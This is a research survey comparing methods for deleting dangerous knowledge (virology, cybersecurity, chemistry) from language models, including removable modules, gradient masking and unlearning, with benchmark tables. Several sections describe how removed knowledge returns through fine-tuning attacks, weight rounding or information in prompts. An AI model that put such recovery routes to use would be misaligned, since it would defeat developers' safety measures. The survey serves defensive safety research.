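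Suppose a model has a core weight *c*, which the developer will keep, and a module weight *m*, which the developer may delete. The model's output on virology text is *c* + *m*, the correct output is 1, and both weights start at 0. Ordinary training raises them together until each is 0.5, so deleting *m* leaves half of the correct output. If the developer masks the gradient of *c* on virology text, *c* stays at 0 and *m* rises to 1, so deleting *m* reduces the output to 0.

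The separation is less clean in real networks. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on WMDP's biology papers.

They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to bring the virology back by training it on two of the biology papers. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above on web text. The increase on biology was nearly as large (0.17) when they excluded the 20 routed words, so the neurons had learned about more than those words. This is evidence of selective removal, but the effect is small. The 20 words also included "cell", "DNA" and "tumor", and they did not test the model on harmless biology.

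### Masking every layer

Part of the damage may come from where the original method applies its mask. It blocks gradients at the activations of a few layers, which also changes the updates to earlier weights, but it still lets the target text change the second weight matrix of each MLP block. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). It calculates all the gradients as usual, then sets those for weights outside the removable part to zero in every layer.

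In each layer, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons. What happens in training depends on the label of the text:

- **Target domain.** The whole model predicts the text, but only the removable weights learn from it.
- **Safe.** The procedure switches the removable weights off. The rest of the model has to predict the text alone, and learns from it.
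- **No label.** The whole model predicts the text and learns from it, as in ordinary training.

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier misses some of the target text. They trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled. To measure *leakage*, they compared each model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, were unlabeled, the largest model was as good at Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With filtering it would be 100% by definition, because a model trains normally on any text the filter misses.

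Leakage in the largest model stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models. But Spanish is about as easy to separate from English as any domain could be, since most of its words appear nowhere else, while virology and medicine share most of their words.

In a second experiment, closer to the real problem, the researchers trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and included its natural errors. For comparison, the researchers used a weak filter that left out the biology articles and a strict filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment.

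The table gives the *compute penalty*, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model would reach that loss with 1% of the computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

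The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because general text made up a larger share of the same amount of training. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it damaged the neighboring subjects far more than the weak filter, which also targeted only biology.

The removal was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture that was half biology until they matched the ordinary model. A model edited with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 92 million each. The SGTM model therefore needed two thirds as many biology tokens as the original training text, which contained about 137 million. SGTM seems to have removed the knowledge, whereas RMU had mostly suppressed it.

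The same model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Its removable part had evidently learned little biology, so the full model would be no use to a developer who wanted to offer it to trusted biologists. A version with 256 removable neurons per layer and looser masking had a penalty of 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. Giving biology better access to the rest of the network made the full model better at biology but the removal less complete.

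### One module for each domain

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed their method for developers who want both versions. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) adds a small group of extra neurons to every MLP block for each sensitive domain. The rest of the model is the core. In the main experiment, the core had 6,400 neurons in each of 24 MLP blocks and each module had 640, which comes to about 49 million weights per module. Training works as follows:

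1. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from a random half of such batches.
2. On a batch of general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. In a fifth of these batches, the procedure also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
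3. After training, the developer deletes the modules for any domains that a particular group of users shouldn't have, and leaves the others in place.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which the core stays frozen whenever the model learns from sensitive text. Anthropic did the research with the company AE Studio.

Roland and colleagues score models by their *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, as a baseline, and record how its loss on each domain falls during training. Then

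compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss) / (all the baseline's steps)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology after *s* steps is 7.5 · *s*^(−0.1), so it finishes with a loss of 2.99. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 3.20, it matches the baseline at about 5,000 steps, and the compute ratio is 0.5. A loss of 3.76 would give a ratio of 0.1. The second half of training lowers the baseline's loss by only 0.21. A small rise in loss can therefore halve the compute ratio, although that rise may reflect the removal of most of the specialist knowledge.

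A developer wants a ratio near 1 for the core and for domains the model should keep, and a low ratio for domains it should lose. How often the core learns from sensitive text affects both ratios. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied this frequency from never to always. The ratio for topics the model should keep rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for topics it should lose also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

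The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains. Three domains were papers on virology, on nuclear physics, and on computer security and related fields such as networking. The fourth was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, which stood in for specialized code. The training data included general papers so that a module couldn't lower its loss merely by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

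Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering required five separate models, one trained on general text alone and four on general text plus a single domain each. For LoRA, they trained a core on general text, froze it, and trained a small adapter for each domain. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the target text. The table gives average compute ratios.

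| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Deleting a GRAM module had almost the same effect as never training on the domain. A fine-tuning attack used about 500,000 tokens from each removed domain, a little over 1% of what the baseline was trained on. It restored most of the knowledge that MaxEnt had hidden, but much less in the other models.

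LoRA did as well as GRAM here without routing any gradients, so keeping most of a domain's influence out of the core seems to matter more than the method used to do it. GRAM did better when several domains were active together. The virology ratio was 0.95 with all four GRAM modules on, but fell to 0.78 with all four LoRA adapters on. GRAM is therefore more practical for a developer who wants many combinations of domains, since four modules allow sixteen.

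Separating domains too much can also make a model worse, because knowledge that every domain needs has to be shared. An older design called DEMix gives each domain its own sub-network in every layer, with no large shared core. On the children's stories, its ratio was only 0.25 on the general topics and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Each sub-network had to learn basic English again, mostly from a small part of the data.

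### What a model predicts without seeing the domain

A model that was never trained on a domain usually still has a compute ratio well above zero on it. Everything it predicts correctly must come from its other knowledge, so the ratio measures how diffuse the domain is. A module can hold nearly all of a domain whose ratio is close to 0, because general text teaches a model almost nothing about it. When the ratio is close to 1, general text teaches nearly the whole domain, and a developer could not remove it without damaging knowledge that the model needs elsewhere.

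The children's stories illustrate this well because each has a labeled topic. These are the ratios for a filtered model trained on 44 of the 48 topics and for a GRAM model with the modules for the other four switched off:

| Missing topic | Filtered model | GRAM, modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Aliens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cultures | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two columns are almost the same, although the topics differ widely. How much a model loses therefore depends mainly on what the topic shares with the other stories. Spaceships are rare in stories about other topics, but a story set in another era still has the families, quarrels and lessons that appear throughout the rest of the collection.

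For the real domains, the LoRA scores better measure what general text teaches, because the LoRA core never learned from any of the four domains. Roland and colleagues published separate scores for a model that kept virology. We calculated the virology figures below from the averages, assuming that each domain's ratio stays the same whichever other modules are on.

| Missing domain | LoRA, adapter off | GRAM, module off |
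|---|---|---|
| Lisp code | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Virology | about 0.63 | about 0.69 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.72 | 0.76 |

By this measure, cybersecurity is the most diffuse of the three dangerous subjects. The gap between it and nuclear physics is several times the margins of error. Virology is only slightly above nuclear physics, and the two could easily be equal.

A model could lose most of the findings that matter to an attacker and still have a fairly high ratio, because most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which any model learns to predict. A ratio of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that a model keeps 69% of its virology. Roland and colleagues looked at a few sample sentences word by word and found that deleting a module raised the loss mainly on specialist terms such as "viral" and "fission".

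The score for Lisp is misleading in the opposite direction. The core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages and must have learned a good deal about loops, functions and errors. But Lisp is written very differently, and next-token loss depends heavily on notation. A ratio of 0.07 shows that the core can't write fluent Lisp, but the core may still be capable of the reasoning behind a Lisp program.

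The same problem affects cybersecurity. Its module learned from research papers, while the core learned from ordinary code, from which we would expect a model to learn much of its skill at finding bugs. Deleting the module removes knowledge of some of the academic literature on security, but nobody has tested whether it makes the model worse at hacking.

Ratios from different studies can't be compared either, so domains can be ranked only within a single experiment. In the Wikipedia experiment, the weak filter's 95% penalty corresponds to a compute ratio of about 0.05 for biology, which would make biology far more separable than virology. But Shilov and colleagues compared their models with a curve fitted across models of different sizes, adjusted the losses before comparing them, and used encyclopedia articles.

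### Missing labels and absorption

Roland and colleagues also removed the labels from a random half of the training data. This is a more realistic test, because no classifier finds every dangerous document. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general text. GRAM kept the core and all the modules switched on for it and let them all learn. With every module then deleted, the models with 400 million parameters had these compute ratios:

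| Method | General text | Removed domains | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed much more than filtering did, which is surprising because it didn't restrict what the core could learn from the unlabeled half. Only some of the advantage disappeared after fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues propose *absorption* as the explanation. They suggest that routing labeled text to a module creates features there that are useful for the whole domain. Those features also reduce the model's prediction error on unlabeled text from the same domain. Because the error drives learning, this leaves little training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features.

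The model with weights *c* and *m* shows why this could work. Suppose half of the virology texts have labels. A labeled text raises only *m*, and an unlabeled one raises both weights equally, so *m* rises twice as fast as *c*. Training stops when the two weights add up to 1, with *m* at 2/3 and *c* at 1/3. Deleting *m* then leaves a third of the correct output. If the labeled half were filtered out instead, *c* would train alone on the rest and, with enough text, reach 1.

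Several results fit this account. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's vectors. Afterwards, that number was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. In another, they tried to remove a model's ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, although it also made the model worse at other stories. DEMix failed in the same test unless every label was present. We would expect this if absorption is real, because DEMix switches off the forest sub-network when it reads an unlabeled story, which prevents the sub-network from helping to reduce the error.

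The most direct evidence comes from the bilingual models. Shilov and colleagues gave a trained model Spanish and English text without masks and measured how strongly each would change the weights. Spanish text mostly changed the removable weights, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, although we would expect Spanish to barely affect them. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

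That measurement also came from a finished model with perfect labels, whereas absorption concerns how features form during training with imperfect labels. Roland and colleagues list absorption as unconfirmed. Repeating the GRAM experiment with the modules switched off on unlabeled text could test it. If absorption is the cause, the core should then learn the removed domains about as well as it does with filtering.

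If absorption does happen, deleting a module probably removes some harmless knowledge too. A biology module would also reduce the error on articles about medicine, so some harmless medical knowledge would accumulate there. This could explain why SGTM had a penalty of 38% on the subjects close to biology, compared with 7% for the weak filter. Roland and colleagues did not measure the loss of harmless medicine or biology separately, so GRAM may have the same problem.

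The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a dangerous method described in the vocabulary of another field. A module trained only on typical virology papers may not help much to predict such a document, and the core would then learn it.

Some separation can arise without any labels. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In standard models, the experts tend to specialize in low-level features such as syntax, but *EMO* (Wang, 2026) describes a way to train the model so that groups of experts specialize in domains such as math and code. A developer still couldn't count on a model trained this way to separate dangerous virology from harmless virology.

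### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes to see how the results change with size, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The table gives compute ratios for models that kept virology, averaged over the three domains they were supposed to lose.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
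|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The removed domains became more separable as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models trained on physics papers mostly learn about language in general, which they could also learn from other text. Larger models would also learn the physics, which they couldn't learn from general text.

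Lisp alone can't explain the later part of the trend. Its ratio in the GRAM model was already 0.07 at 800 million parameters, so it had little room to fall. For the average to drop from 0.49 to 0.42, the ratios for nuclear physics and cybersecurity must have fallen by at least 0.07 on average. This is modest evidence that diffuseness depends on model size as well as subject, though there was only one run at 5 billion parameters.

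The improvement in resistance to fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks because the attack always used about 500,000 tokens per domain. That was over a fifth of the domain's training text for the smallest models but only about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a large model would presumably collect more text.

The ratios also compare each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better in absolute terms than the smaller ones at the domains they are supposed to have lost. A large model without its virology module might therefore be more useful to an attacker than a small model with one.

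### Real tasks and entangled abilities

All of these studies measure a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, and Roland and colleagues did not test their models on real tasks either. Loss usually predicts performance on tasks fairly well, but a module could be an exception, because a small rise in average loss could mean that the model has lost a few crucial facts or that it has kept most of them. A sensible next step would be to test the larger models on WMDP with the modules on and off.

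Nobody has tried the method on a frontier model. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The method would complicate training, and developers would have to choose the domains before training begins, unless they find a way to move knowledge within an existing model.

It is also unclear whether the separation would survive post-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking during post-training, despite Moonshot's filtering. If a GRAM model improved in the same way, its new skill might develop in the core, where deleting the cybersecurity module would not affect it.

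Deleting a module also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to share this weakness with O'Brien's models, which were trained on filtered data.

The hardest problem is that some dangerous abilities may consist largely of ordinary ones. Cloud and colleagues give the example of a model that learns enough general biology to help make a weapon without ever reading about weapons. Filtering out more biology would eventually make the model useless at biology. They hope routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities and so achieve a better compromise, but accept that removing one ability may necessarily damage others that depend on it. Roland and colleagues leave open whether abilities are so entangled that filtering is impractical. If filtering is impractical, GRAM would be too, since at best it matches a filter with perfect labels.

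## Domains compared within the same models

Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are hard to compare when each result comes from a different model, method and set of texts. Two studies from 2026 avoid much of this problem by applying the same methods to several domains in one model. The first covers Harry Potter, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The second moves knowledge of biology and cybersecurity into removable parts of already trained models.

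### Four domains in one model

*Forgetting That Sticks* introduces an unlearning method called MANSU and compares it with older methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It uses MUSE for Harry Potter and WMDP for the other three domains. Each cell shows the domain score followed by the MMLU score, both in percent.

| Method | Harry Potter | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.5 / 60.3 | 76.3 / 60.3 | 53.3 / 60.3 | 47.7 / 60.3 |
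| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 57.0 | 26.0 / 23.5 | 49.3 / 55.0 | 35.7 / 54.3 |
| Gradient ascent, three layers | 0.0 / 58.3 | 54.7 / 48.3 | 42.7 / 52.5 | 28.3 / 48.0 |
| NPO | 1.3 / 55.3 | 44.3 / 56.3 | 25.3 / 53.8 | 34.0 / 56.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 / 53.9 | 25.0 / 29.5 | 23.3 / 19.5 | 27.0 / 19.5 |
| GU+SimNPO | 0.0 / 57.5 | 23.0 / 20.0 | 27.3 / 23.0 | 30.0 / 29.7 |
| MANSU | 0.5 / 59.1 | 43.0 / 57.3 | 33.3 / 58.4 | 32.3 / 58.6 |

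Gradient ascent trains the model with the sign of the loss reversed. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, and GU+SimNPO is also designed to avoid changes that would affect the retained text.

Harry Potter looks easy to separate, since all six methods reduced the score to about zero and left MMLU between 53.9% and 59.1%. Biology looks much harder, since the three methods that reduced the score to chance also left MMLU below 30%, which means they largely wrecked the model. NPO reduced the chemistry score to chance and left MMLU at 53.8%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if chemistry were the most entangled domain, as Li and colleagues judged it to be.

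The biology result in the table is uncertain because the paper reports the SimNPO run twice with different numbers. A later table gives a biology score of 24.3% and an MMLU score of 55.3%. If those numbers are right, SimNPO removed all of the measured biology knowledge while lowering the MMLU score by five points, and biology looks no more entangled than chemistry.

NPO's success with chemistry may also reflect only stronger unlearning in that domain. By the share-removed formula, NPO removed 99% of the chemistry score, 62% of the biology score and 60% of the cybersecurity score, along with 18%, 11% and 10% of the above-chance MMLU score, respectively. In each domain, the model lost five or six percent of its domain score for every percent of MMLU. This comparison is rough because MMLU losses need not rise in proportion to domain losses, but it gives no reason to think that chemistry was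 easier to separate. MANSU removed similar shares in all three domains (65% of biology, 71% of chemistry and 68% of cybersecurity).

The order changes in a second model, Qwen3-8B. There MANSU removed 34% of biology, 82% of chemistry and only 14% of cybersecurity, with little loss on MMLU. GU+SimNPO removed 71% of cybersecurity with a 5% loss in MMLU score, 97% of biology with a 35% loss, and all of chemistry with an 84% loss. Chemistry was therefore the easiest domain for MANSU to remove, but removing it with GU+SimNPO did the most damage to MMLU. Qwen scored only 2.4% on Harry Potter before any editing, so it can't be used to check the result for the fictional world.

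Das and Roy applied the same method to all three dangerous domains in Qwen3-8B. It removed 68% of biology, 60% of chemistry and 59% of cybersecurity. In two smaller models, it again removed slightly more of biology than of the other two domains, which were about equal.

However, the two papers report different scores for the unedited Qwen3-8B. Das and Roy report 64.8% for biology and 61.7% for cybersecurity, while *Forgetting That Sticks* reports 80.3% and 53.7%. The gap between the domains is 3 points in the first paper and 27 in the second. Sampling error can't plausibly explain this difference, so the choice of questions or the way of asking them must matter a great deal.

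### Whether the chosen layers mattered

MANSU is meant to find where the model keeps a domain and to edit only that part. It works in three steps:

1. It estimates how much each MLP block contributes to the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones on 50 questions, and selects the top five layers.
2. It trains only those blocks to make the right answers less likely. It skips weights that matter most for other text, and penalizes changes in the model's predictions on sample questions from MMLU.
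3. It enlarges any change that is too small to survive compression.

The third step addresses compression, which can bring the knowledge back. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. In Llama, neighboring values are about 0.0008 apart, but gradient ascent moved a typical weight by only 0.000001. Most weights therefore round to the same value they would have had without the edit.

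In Qwen3-8B, rounding the weights raised the cybersecurity score from 27.0% to 40.3% after SimNPO and from 33.3% to 44.3% after GU+SimNPO. Much of the cybersecurity knowledge was evidently still in the weights. Biology knowledge did not return in the same test, but the biology edits had also damaged the model more.

To test the first step, the researchers replaced the five selected layers with five random ones. The biology score fell from 76.3% to 50.0% with the random layers, compared with 43.0% with the selected ones. The random layers therefore produced about four fifths as much forgetting as the selected layers, and even the layers that the method ranked least important produced nearly two thirds as much. This would be expected if edits in many different places can disrupt the same answers, as Hase and colleagues found for single facts.

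The paper is also inconsistent about how much the selected layers harmed other knowledge. It reports an MMLU score of 57.3% for them, compared with 47.0% for the random layers, but elsewhere it lists a drop of 11.5 points for the same settings, which implies a score of 48.8%. The lower score fits better with the runs at slightly weaker and slightly stronger settings, which scored 50.1% and 47.9%. If that score is correct, choosing the layers carefully did almost nothing to protect other knowledge.

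### Moving biology and cybersecurity into removable experts

The removable modules described in the previous section require a developer to train a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to create something similar in a finished model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models and has four steps:

1. In every layer, they find the eight experts that the router uses much more on hazardous text than on general text. They add a copy of each and weaken the originals.
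2. They continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts and the router. General text passes through the original experts alone and updates only them and the router. Further penalties push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
3. They delete the new experts.
4. They apply a light version of RMU to the experts that remain in a few early layers, to clean up what is left.

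In four of the six cases, including all three for cybersecurity, the settings kept the new experts fixed during step 2, so they stayed close copies of existing experts while the original experts and the router changed. REX therefore relies partly on how the model already divides work among its experts.

The table gives WMDP scores for three models. The last two columns give the shares of the above-chance scores lost after all four steps.

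| Model and domain | Original | Experts deleted | After cleanup | WMDP removed | MMLU removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 87% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 90% | 3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 92% | 7% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 96% | 2% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 84% | 11% |
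| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 83% | 5% |

The method removed about the same share of both domains, but removing biology cost two to four times as much of the MMLU score.

Deleting the experts lowered Intern-S2's biology score from 79.4% (the score after step 2) to 64.3%, and the cleanup caused most of the remaining drop. Deleting the same number of random experts left the score at 78.9% on average, so the targeted experts did contain something specific to biology, but most of what the model could answer did not depend on them.

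Some of Qwen3.5's biology knowledge must have been outside the deleted experts, because the model scored 62.9% without them before the RMU cleanup. After the cleanup, restoring the experts raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues take this increase as evidence that the experts store the knowledge, but the restored experts may also have helped the model work around the disruption that RMU caused.

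After step 2, the new experts had 65% to 76% of the routing weight on biology text, compared with 35% to 47% on cybersecurity text. (The routing weight is how much each selected expert contributes to a layer's output.) The researchers suggest that the difference arose because they trained on about 160 million tokens of hazardous biology text and only 7 million of cybersecurity text. It therefore may not show that biology is easier to gather in one place.

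The shares before training make a fairer comparison. The copies made up only 3% to 6% of the experts in a layer, but they already had 17% to 27% of the routing weight on biology text and 15% to 22% on cybersecurity text. By this measure, the router concentrated the two domains to a similar degree. The shares measure only which experts receive the text, and an expert can receive a token without holding the facts needed to continue the text.

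### What returned after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material. In one version, they put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, as a developer could do before publishing a model. In the other, they fine-tuned the model without the new experts, which is all an outside user could do. The table compares both with a model edited by RMU alone.

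| Model and domain | REX before | Experts attached during fine-tuning | Experts absent | RMU alone, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 44.1 → 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 27.5 → 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 37.4 → 82.0% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 35.7 → 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 29.2 → 60.8% |
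| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 26.8 → 35.7% |

With the experts attached, 53% to 83% of the biology removal survived, compared with 79% to 100% for cybersecurity. With the experts absent, the figures were 35% to 51% for biology and about 70% to 75% for cybersecurity. The biology scores rose substantially without any life-science texts, so most of the knowledge that returned must have been in the weights.

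With the experts absent, Qwen3.5 scored 63.0% on biology after fine-tuning, almost the same as the 62.9% it scored after the experts were deleted but before the cleanup. Intern-S2 scored 64.6%, compared with 64.3% before the cleanup. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning reversed the cleanup but not the deletion. If so, REX removed about a third of the measured biology knowledge from both models and suppressed most of the rest. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning on biology texts, which an attacker would probably use.

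In their RMU comparison, the researchers used a learning rate five times as high for cybersecurity as for biology. They also chose the best checkpoint for cybersecurity using its WMDP and MMLU scores, but took the final one for biology. A stronger edit may take longer to undo even if the knowledge is equally entangled, so the comparison does not establish that cybersecurity is easier to remove permanently.

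### How the test changes the ranking

Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU in Jin and colleagues' classification, while four computer-science subjects make up 3%. An edit that destroys knowledge close to cybersecurity therefore barely changes the average MMLU score.

Scores on neighboring subjects fell by much more similar amounts, 20 to 22 points when REX removed biology and 15 to 23 when it removed cybersecurity. Averaged over the three models, removing biology lowered the MMLU score by 4.9 points and removing cybersecurity lowered it by 1.7. If computer science had also made up 15% of the test, the drop from removing cybersecurity would have been about 4.0 points. Most of the apparent difference between the domains comes from the composition of MMLU.

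Computer security is one of the four computer-science subjects and has about a quarter of their questions. If its score fell from 82% to chance and the others didn't change, the group's average would fall by about 14 points. The losses might therefore be mostly in introductory security, as they were when Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr, and be weak evidence about programming ability. Neither study tested whether the edited models could still write or debug code.

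Results on math problems hint at what such a test might find. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, cut Qwen3.5's cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 36.9%. MMLU fell by less than four points, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require written working, fell from 85.8% to zero. The high learning rate may have caused this drop, and the scoring requires answers in an exact format. Still, a model can lose the ability to work through a problem while keeping its multiple-choice scores. In Gemma 4, REX lowered the GSM8K score by 18 points when it removed cybersecurity knowledge and by 5 when it removed biology knowledge, though later fine-tuning reversed most of the 18-point loss.

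The text before a harmless question can also affect the answer. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. A model edited with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU normally and 29.4% in this test. It could say that chlorophyll makes plants green, but wrote gibberish when the same question followed a harmless introduction that mentioned biosecurity.

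Much of RMU's loss came from RMU itself, not just from the distraction that an extra question might cause in any model. Ling and colleagues' own method, which moves the model's activity on hazardous text toward its activity on harmless text, lost less when the extra question was added, falling from 56.6% to 43.0%. Ordinary MMLU scores alone would have made the two edits look equally selective.

The test for Harry Potter may be the most misleading. MMLU contains almost nothing related to the novels, so a stable score shows only that the edits left unrelated subjects intact. *Forgetting That Sticks* also reports a "utility" score for MUSE, which should stay high, but it was between zero and 1.3% after each of the six edits in the table. If this is MUSE's usual measure, based on the fan encyclopedia, the methods destroyed knowledge of its contents as completely as knowledge of the novels.

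MANSU shows the same contrast in the dangerous domains. According to the main table, it removed only 5% to 8% of the above-chance MMLU score, partly because its training penalized changes on MMLU samples. On WMDP questions that the paper labels as a retain set, it removed 38% to 48%. A developer might be happy to lose those answers too, but the edit was much less precise within a domain than one would expect from the MMLU score.

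The Harry Potter score is also on a different scale. A model that writes nonsense scores zero on MUSE but would still get about 25% on WMDP by guessing.

Cybersecurity scores have little room to fall, since Llama started only 22.7 points above chance there, compared with 51.3 in biology. The stated sample is 100 questions per domain, but most of the scores look like fractions of 300. The sampling margin at a score near 50% is therefore between 6 and 10 points, depending on the actual number of questions. That is a quarter to nearly half of Llama's range above chance in cybersecurity.

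A cybersecurity score at chance also means that an edit has gone too far. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers checked 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. A model that got 58% on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest would score about 30% (0.16 × 58 + 0.84 × 25). REX lowered Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 to slightly below that, so it probably removed some harmless knowledge too.

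### Why domains might differ

The amount of text can affect the results in two ways. A fact that appears often in the training data may be harder to remove, and a larger forget set may do more damage. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested the first effect by training small models on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group repeated ten times as often as the others. They used gradient ascent to make the models forget answers about people's employers. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both the common and the rare biographies. But when they asked the model to complete the biographies instead, it scored about 20 points higher on the common ones.

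A similar effect appeared for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. This might help explain why a domain full of textbook knowledge resists removal. It also makes Harry Potter's scores of zero look more suspicious, since the novels and discussions of them must be common in web text. In the biography experiment, question-answering scores fell just as far for common facts as for less common ones, even though the models could still reproduce more of the common facts.

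The forget set can also make a domain look more entangled than it is. *Confess What You Know* (2026) separates the damage from unlearning texts a model had memorized from the damage from unlearning texts it had never seen. Unlearning the unseen texts caused most of the harm to other knowledge and removed nothing. The WMDP biology texts are specialist papers and contain more than ten times as many tokens as the cybersecurity texts. A model has probably learned only part of what they contain, so some of the extra damage from unlearning biology could come from papers whose findings the model never knew.

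A second explanation is overlap with harmless text. Unlearning harms neighboring knowledge even when the facts to be forgotten are invented. In *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark about fictitious authors, making a model forget some of these authors harmed its answers about the other fictitious authors more than its answers about real ones. The overlap may be larger for real subjects, because facts added by fine-tuning tend to be isolated. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that two vision-language models lost fine-tuned facts within one pass through the data to be forgotten, but lost knowledge from their original training much more slowly.

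Overlap also affects which knowledge remains after unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) describes a classifier that uses measures of entanglement to predict, before unlearning, which knowledge will leak afterwards. At its best, the classifier ranks an item that leaks above one that doesn't 83% of the time.

The evidence is less clear on whether overlap differs much between biology and cybersecurity. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) treats cybersecurity as the harder case. Its method marks dangerous passages with a special token, and for biology it needed only general Wikipedia text as a retain set. For cybersecurity, the researchers added 4,173 documents from the same field because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous material and the model would otherwise refuse too much. But REX damaged neighboring knowledge about equally in both domains, which suggests that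 any difference in overlap is modest, at least for the knowledge that MMLU tests.

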